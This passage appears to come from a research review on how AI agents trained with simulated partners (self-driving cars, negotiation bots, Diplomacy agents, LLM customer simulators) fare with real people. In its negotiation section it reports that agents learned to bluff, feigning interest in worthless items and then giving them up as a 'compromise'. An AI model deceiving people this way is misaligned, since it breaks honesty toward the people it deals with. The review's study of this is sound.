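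The drivers in these recordings were also responding mostly to other people. Rahmani and colleagues found 2,609 close encounters at all-way stops in data from Waymo and the ride-hailing company Lyft, and 63% involved two human drivers. The others involved the automated car recording the scene, so the data show some reactions to automated cars, but only to those cars' driving styles. A clone trained on such records may learn how people respond to one another and still be wrong about how they would respond to a new automated car.

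Simulated drivers that respond to the car being tested are an alternative to replayed traffic. Chang and colleagues tested 38 driving programs in three kinds of traffic: replayed cars, cars driven by an imitation model, and SPACeR agents. The programs' scores in replayed traffic agreed less with their scores in SPACeR traffic than with those in imitation-model traffic. The researchers interpret this as a sign that SPACeR cars react more. But the scores could also differ because the cars react in ways that human drivers wouldn't. Only tests with people can show which kind of traffic best predicts how people drive.

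Such tests are rare. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) reviewed research on cars designed to take other drivers' reactions into account, and most of the designs had been tested only in simulations without human drivers. One of the most thorough tests with people had 24 participants, who each met the automated car only three times. More realistic images don't make up for the lack of human drivers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that self-play driving can carry over from simulated camera images to real ones, but real images in a benchmark don't react to the car either.

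### How people drive around automated cars

Rahmani and colleagues review several studies in which people drove differently around cars that were, or looked, automated. In an experiment with an automated Chevrolet Bolt, people felt more comfortable following it than a human-driven car and left shorter gaps behind it. In a Dutch study, a hidden person drove a car that looked automated, and some drivers merged abruptly in front of it. In another experiment, only people who trusted the technology left shorter gaps. A further study found that aggressive drivers were the most likely to exploit automated cars.

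In their own analysis of the Waymo and Lyft data, Rahmani and colleagues measured the time between the first car leaving the point where two paths met and the second car reaching it. The table gives the averages in seconds.

| First car, second car | Waymo, crossing | Waymo, merging | Lyft, crossing | Lyft, merging |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human, human | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Automated, human | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
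| Human, automated | 5.3 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

The automated cars, especially Lyft's, left longer gaps than people did. People left shorter gaps after an automated car than after another person, though the difference was less certain for Waymo's cars than for Lyft's. People also had to be ready to brake harder when an automated car went first. The researchers suggest that people were unsure whether the car would go or yield.

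Lyft's cars needed to brake harder behind human drivers than Waymo's did, which Rahmani and colleagues interpret as a sign that drivers were forcing Lyft's cars to give way. If so, people respond to a company's driving style and not just to automation. However, all the Lyft data came from Palo Alto, while Waymo's came from six cities, so local driving habits may explain part of the difference.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that people respond to what an automated car does. It analyzes data from 50 people who drove through a four-way junction in virtual reality. An automated car matched each driver's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded before going on, one never yielded, and the third decided with the help of a network trained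 on encounters between human drivers.

People went first in 76% of trials with the yielding car, 58% with the human-like car and 5% with the car that never yielded. Much of this follows from how the cars were programmed. The more revealing result is that the yielding car still went first in almost a quarter of its trials, so people did not always go when the car was ready to let them.

The researchers also fitted a simple model that predicts how much people accelerate or brake from the recent movements of both cars. In one layout where the automated car went first, people braked when the yielding or human-like car was close, but accelerated when facing the car that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to clear the junction quickly. In a layout with no clear right of way, people facing the yielding car started to accelerate early, then braked and waited. These comparisons are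 mostly visual, and some are based on fewer than ten trials, so the details are less certain than the general finding that people adjust to the other car.

This experiment shows people responding within an encounter, as a fixed partner can, but not whether earlier encounters change how they approach later ones.

### Do field data show adaptation or selection?

Rahmani and colleagues also cite critics who doubt that the shorter gaps in field data come from people changing their behaviour. The critics point to biases in what an automated car records, differences between drivers, and differences in how automated and human-driven cars move.

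Selection alone could produce the pattern. Suppose half of all drivers follow one second behind any car and the other half follow two seconds behind, for an average gap of 1.5 seconds. If other cars often slip into the longer gaps, so that the recording car captures only half as many of the two-second drivers, the average gap in its records falls to about 1.3 seconds.

The way automated cars move could have a similar effect at junctions. If an automated car takes longer to clear the crossing point, the next driver arrives sooner after it has left, even if that driver behaves as usual. Field data usually can't separate these explanations, because they rarely show the same person following both an automated car and a human-driven one. The experiments with the Bolt and the disguised car avoid some of these problems, but their participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were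 being studied.

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) compared the same people over many encounters. Thirty participants in a driving simulator each faced 130 situations in which they could overtake a slow car while another car approached. They believed that the approaching car was automated in one session and driven by a researcher sitting beside them in the other, but the same program controlled it in both.

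Participants were about equally likely to overtake in both sessions (p = .29), and there was no evidence that their behavior differed between sessions (p = .30), but individuals differed substantially from one another. Brief braking by the approaching car, which the researchers had designed as a signal, did not make people more likely to overtake.

This is good evidence that the label "automated" has little effect by itself, at least when people overtake on a rural road. It is weaker evidence against learning, because the approaching car followed a preset pattern whatever the participant did, so nobody could discover that it would back down if they pushed in. Comparing the two sessions could also miss learning in the first few trials.

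Other studies have found that people accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars. Mohammad and colleagues note that two of these told participants beforehand how such cars behave, while the studies that gave no such information found no difference. This may be because people take more risks once they believe an automated car will avoid a collision. Participants who had been told what to expect started with that belief, and other drivers might develop it through experience.

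Drivers in real traffic have many chances to learn how robotaxis behave and take advantage of it. Broaddus and colleagues report that Waymo's robotaxis make 400,000 trips a week, and cars from one company tend to drive alike. A driver who learns that one stranger is cautious can rarely use that knowledge again, but a driver who learns that one robotaxi always brakes can try to take advantage of the next one too. This makes the problem in the earlier roadworks example, where the driver behind remembered the first meeting, more likely. None of the self-play traffic described here includes drivers who remember how a company's cars behave, and adding 30 minutes of recorded driving would not supply them.

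## Negotiation with people after training on simulated counterparts

Negotiators, like drivers, want different things but can both lose if they fail to coordinate. They can also refuse to deal with each other at all. A seller wants a high price and a buyer wants a low one, but there may be many prices that both prefer to no sale, and both are worse off if they can't agree on one.

People also care about more than what they get. They may turn down a profitable deal because it seems unfair, keep a promise even when doing so leaves them worse off, or refuse to help someone who treated them badly before. A simulated counterpart that only maximises its own payoff does these things only when they increase that payoff.

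### An offer that works in training and fails with people

Suppose an agent makes one offer to split $10 with a partner in whole dollars, and both get nothing if the partner refuses. A partner who cares only about money accepts $1, so an agent trained with such partners learns to offer $1. If the agent offers $1 to a person who would rather get nothing than accept less than $4, the person refuses and the agent earns nothing, but it would have earned $6 by offering $4.

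People differ in how low an offer they will accept. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show what each offer would earn on average.

| Offer | Agent keeps if accepted | People who accept | Agent's expected earnings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | $9 | 10% | $0.90 |
| $2 | $8 | 30% | $2.40 |
| $3 | $7 | 60% | $4.20 |
| $4 | $6 | 90% | $5.40 |
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 |

The agent earned $9 in training and earns $0.90 with people, a score drop of $8.10. No offer earns more than $5.40 with these people, so $3.60 of the drop was unavoidable and the other $4.50 is regret. An agent that wrongly expected everyone to insist on half would offer $5 and earn only $0.40 less than the best offer. With these numbers, training with partners who accept too much costs far more than training with partners who accept too little.

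### Training a negotiator on human dialogues

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English and tested them with people. Two players had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player's values for the whole set added up to 10 points, and neither could see the other's values. Both wanted some of the same items, so they could not both score 10. They exchanged messages until one declared a deal, and then each separately entered the split they thought they had agreed on. If the two entries differed, neither scored. After ten turns they could also give up, and then both scored nothing.

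The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Mechanical Turk. The pairs agreed on a split 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points per person.

A network then learned to predict each word of these dialogues and the final split. This clone wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. To make it bargain harder, the researchers used reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the clone as the other negotiator. After each dialogue, the word that the agent had written at position $t$ received credit

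$$R_t = \gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu),$$

where $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is its average score so far, $T$ is the length of the dialogue and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If the agent scored 8 when its average was 6, its last word would receive a credit of 2 and a word 20 places earlier about 0.7. Words that earned positive credit became more likely in future.

When both negotiators were learning, their messages drifted away from human language, much as self-play agents in Hanabi drift towards private hints. Freezing the partner helped prevent this, because the partner had learned only from human sentences. The researchers also trained the agent on human dialogues again after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

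A little drift remained after reinforcement learning. Perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point, rose from 5.47 for the clone to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily mean worse English, since an agent that bargains differently will also say different things.

Some versions of the agent also planned ahead by drafting ten messages before each turn, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the message with the highest average score. The agent's own network generated the other side's replies in these simulations, so the agent relied on a simulated partner even while talking to a real person.

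### Higher scores in simulation, fewer deals with people

The table shows how four versions did with the clone and with people. A failed negotiation counts as zero points.

| Agent | Points with the clone | Deals with the clone | Points with people | People's own points | Deals with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clone | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
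| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent that combined reinforcement learning and planning scored 2.9 points more with the clone as its partner than the clone did with the same partner. That advantage disappeared with people. Lewis and colleagues conclude that training for reward produced better negotiators than imitation. This is true of the deals people accepted, in which the combined agent averaged 8.0 points and the clone 6.2. The combined agent was also the only one that outscored its human partners. But people rejected so many of its deals that it earned slightly less overall than the clone. Together, the combined agent and its human partner earned 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the clone and its human partner.

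The combined agent scored 3.7 points lower with people than with the clone. Most of the drop came from failed deals. If people had made deals as often as the clone did, on the terms of the deals they did make, the agent would have averaged about 7.6 points with them. Its regret was at least 0.6 points, because the agent that only planned scored that much higher with people, at 5.2.

Lewis and colleagues report that people often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an uncompromising partner, a behavior the simulated partner did not capture. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. The participants thought they were negotiating with other people, so they were not rejecting these offers for coming from a machine.

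Refusing a deal may have cost people very little money. The researchers paid 15 cents for each dialogue collected for training, plus a 5-cent bonus only for a maximum score. If they paid the same way in the test, a person who walked away gave up points but usually no cash. People with more at stake might have accepted more of the agent's demands.

A fifth of the human dialogues ended without an agreement, so the clone's training data included failed negotiations. But, as with recorded traffic, the data showed how people respond to one another, and probably few of those people had dealt with someone who never gave way.

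The agents also learned to bluff, sometimes pretending to want an item that was worthless to them and later giving it up as a "compromise". The experiment does not show whether this would keep working on someone who had negotiated with the same agent before and learned not to trust it.

### Several stable ways to play Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, and players need such help to make progress, although only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves.

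Suppose France and Germany both want to attack a third player. France could attack with German support, or Germany with French support. Either plan works if both countries follow it, but nothing happens if both choose to support. Each plan is a stable convention because neither country gains by abandoning it alone.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there are no allies to coordinate with, averaging 78% of the points over 26 games after an adjustment for luck.

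The researchers then trained DORA for the full game and tested it against human-like agents. SearchBot, the strongest of these, plans its moves with networks trained on human games. The table shows the share of points one agent won when playing against six copies of another. Equally good players would average 14.3% each.

| One agent | Among six copies of | Share of points |
|---|---|---:|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
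| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot and DORA each did worse than average among six copies of the other. This suggests that they had learned incompatible ways to play, since SearchBot should have done well if DORA were simply a weak player. DORA also did badly among copies from a different run of its own training, so self-play had not led to one best way of playing. The agent that started from human play did very well among SearchBots but could not compete with a group of DORAs. All these results come from games between programs.

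### The Diplomacy tournament with people

A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported tests of DORA and three other agents with people. Two were versions of Diplodocus, a new agent trained with human-regularised reinforcement learning. During training, some simulated players stayed close to a clone of human play, while others put more weight on winning. Diplodocus itself played to win but modelled other players as acting more like people. The remaining agent was a best response to the clone.

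Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The table compares the agents' average scores in this tournament with their scores among a mix of artificial players.

| Agent | Among artificial players | Among people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
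| Best response to a clone | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

DORA played about as well as an average participant, even though the same method had beaten top players in the two-player game. Diplodocus-High scored 14 percentage points more, so DORA's regret was at least that large. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so this gap is fairly secure, but the difference between Diplodocus and the best response to the clone is not. The researchers say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

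As in Hanabi, starting from a model of human play was not enough. Agents that were not kept close to that model became worse at predicting human moves during self-play, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted those moves well.

Three expert players also judged the agents' play without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

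Cicero, which Meta presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), added private conversations. It first planned moves for itself and for the player it was talking to, using a method related to the one behind Diplodocus. A language model trained on human players' messages then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Cicero could propose a joint attack and get a reply before committing to it, while a player who can't send messages has to guess which plan an ally is following. Because reinforcement learning shaped Cicero's plans but not its wording, it avoided the language drift in the 2017 experiment.

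In 40 online games with 82 people, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. No silent version of Cicero played in those games, so the result does not show how much of its success came from talking.

### Language models that bargain in place of people

A modern language model can play the other side of a negotiation without special training, which makes it a convenient substitute for a person. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people and language models in the same trading game. Three players started with coloured chips, which each player valued differently, and took turns proposing trades. The 216 people received the value they gained as a cash bonus. The researchers then replayed the games with groups of language models, using the same chips and values.

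With three colours of chip, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but they traded differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. Copies of GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies usually accepted.

A third kind of player, a program written for this game, did best, with 74–80% of the largest possible gain. It assumed that others would accept any trade that left them better off. This was true in its own groups, where every player ran the same program. But people might refuse a profitable but lopsided trade, as in the $10 example. The study can't show whether they would, because people and programs never played in the same group. Its language models also date from 2024, so newer ones may bargain differently.

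Price negotiations in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) show a similar tendency to concede among language models. People opened and settled near $230,000, the midpoint between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest. They tended to hold firm for a while and then concede a lot at once. GPT-4.1-mini hardly held firm at all when buying. Two of the models ended up near $225,000, the seller's lowest acceptable price, even when they were selling. But GPT-4o-mini was slightly more rigid than people when selling.

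Other evidence is more favourable to simulation. The annotated bibliography in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) includes a study in which language models generally negotiated much as people do. How well a model can stand in for a person probably depends on the model, the task and which behaviour matters.

### Simulated customers are politer and more patient

Assistance tasks raise the same problem, since a customer and a service agent may disagree about what the company should do. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. GPT-5.2 was the service agent in the main comparison. The table shows how often customers' messages had certain features.

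| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Tries a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also complained and blamed the agent more, while simulated customers often politely suggested another way to solve the problem. They also tended to give all the relevant details at once, so the agent had less to find out. The researchers detected these features mainly by matching words. They counted complaints throughout the conversation, not only after the agent made a mistake, so the results don't measure how people responded to a particular error.

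The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, with a success rate as high as 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models had trouble following the task instructions.

Telling a simulator how it differs from people is not enough to make it more lifelike. The researchers told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulated customers and asked it to act accordingly. Some features became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Real people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

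Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can either underestimate or overestimate how well an agent does with people. They tested a GPT-4o service agent on 18 retail tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

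The first gap may partly reflect chance. The researchers graded each task's difficulty on just five simulated attempts, so some tasks may have looked impossible because of bad luck. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the second gap, because people did so much worse than the simulation on moderately difficult tasks.

The simulation was also more accurate for some groups of people than for others. Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average difference between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who relied on simulated customers could therefore fail to notice which people the agent served worst.

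### Do simulated people rank agents correctly?

A simulator that exaggerates every agent's success could still rank the agents correctly, which is often all a developer needs. Neither customer-service study tested this. Seshadri and colleagues used only one service agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second agent, but did so to check whether the same simulators were still the most lifelike. They recommend checking the agents' ranking by having people try a smaller set of tasks.

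The older experiments differ on whether agents rank the same with people as with artificial players. In the 2017 negotiations, the agent with both reinforcement learning and planning came first when negotiating with the clone but third of four with people, while the clone rose from last to second. In Diplomacy, the ranking among artificial players stayed the same with people, except that the two nearly equal versions of Diplodocus changed places.

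The choice of test partners may be one reason for the difference. The negotiation agents were tested with the same clone they had trained with, so they had learned to exploit its weaknesses. The Diplomacy agents were tested with a variety of artificial players, many of them built from human games. Four agents in each study are too few to tell whether this explains the difference.

### Do people cooperate less with a machine?

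Participants in the 2017 negotiations thought they were talking to a person, and Diplomacy players did not know which player was the agent. But people will often know they are dealing with a machine, and this may change how they behave. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

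In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot that learned during the game. They told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. This separates the effect of what participants were told from the effect of how their partner played.

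Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. There was no significant gap in the first round, but one appeared in the second and lasted for the rest of the game, even though the bot was good at sustaining cooperation. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human had essentially no effect.

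The bot also adapted to this treatment. Its expected payoff started at the level of mutual cooperation and fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, which made the bot less likely to try to restore cooperation. A simulated partner that treats people and bots the same would not produce this pattern.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls this "machine penalty" a recurrent finding, but it does not appear in every experiment. In the overtaking experiment described earlier, drivers behaved much the same whether they thought the approaching car was automated or driven by a person. Ishowo-Oloko's participants could profit at their partner's expense, which may have contributed to the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite a study in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a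 person would, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

### When people can talk to the machine

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether conversation changes this. In their experiment, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which averaged about five rounds. Most played with GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. The others played with people and could chat before every round.

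| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---:|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | About 77% |

Once they could talk, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. The eight-point difference in the AI's favour was borderline significant and no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. The AI nearly always cooperated at the start and rarely defected first, so people had little to argue about after the first chat.

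The experiment does not show that talking removed a machine penalty. It had no human pairs without chat, so we don't know whether people would have cooperated less with the AI than with a person when they couldn't chat. The AI and the human partners also played differently, whereas the 2019 experiment varied the label given to the same kind of partner. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI and 40 with a person, partly to allow for the AI's slower replies. The human pairs and the people who played the AI without chat were also at a different university from the other two groups.

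People seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. The researchers estimated that 40% of those with a human partner played tit-for-tat, repaying cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. None did so with the AI when they could chat every round, and 40% cooperated unconditionally. This difference is uncertain, because the two strategies look identical as long as nobody defects.

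Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected they carried out their threats only about half the time. An agent that defected once would gain 7 points. If its partner then defected for the rest of the game, the agent would lose 13 points a round compared with mutual cooperation, or 52 points over the average of four remaining rounds. If partners followed through only half the time, the expected loss would be 26 points. An agent trained with partners who carried out every threat would still be right to cooperate, since 26 is more than 7, but it would overestimate how often people punish defection.
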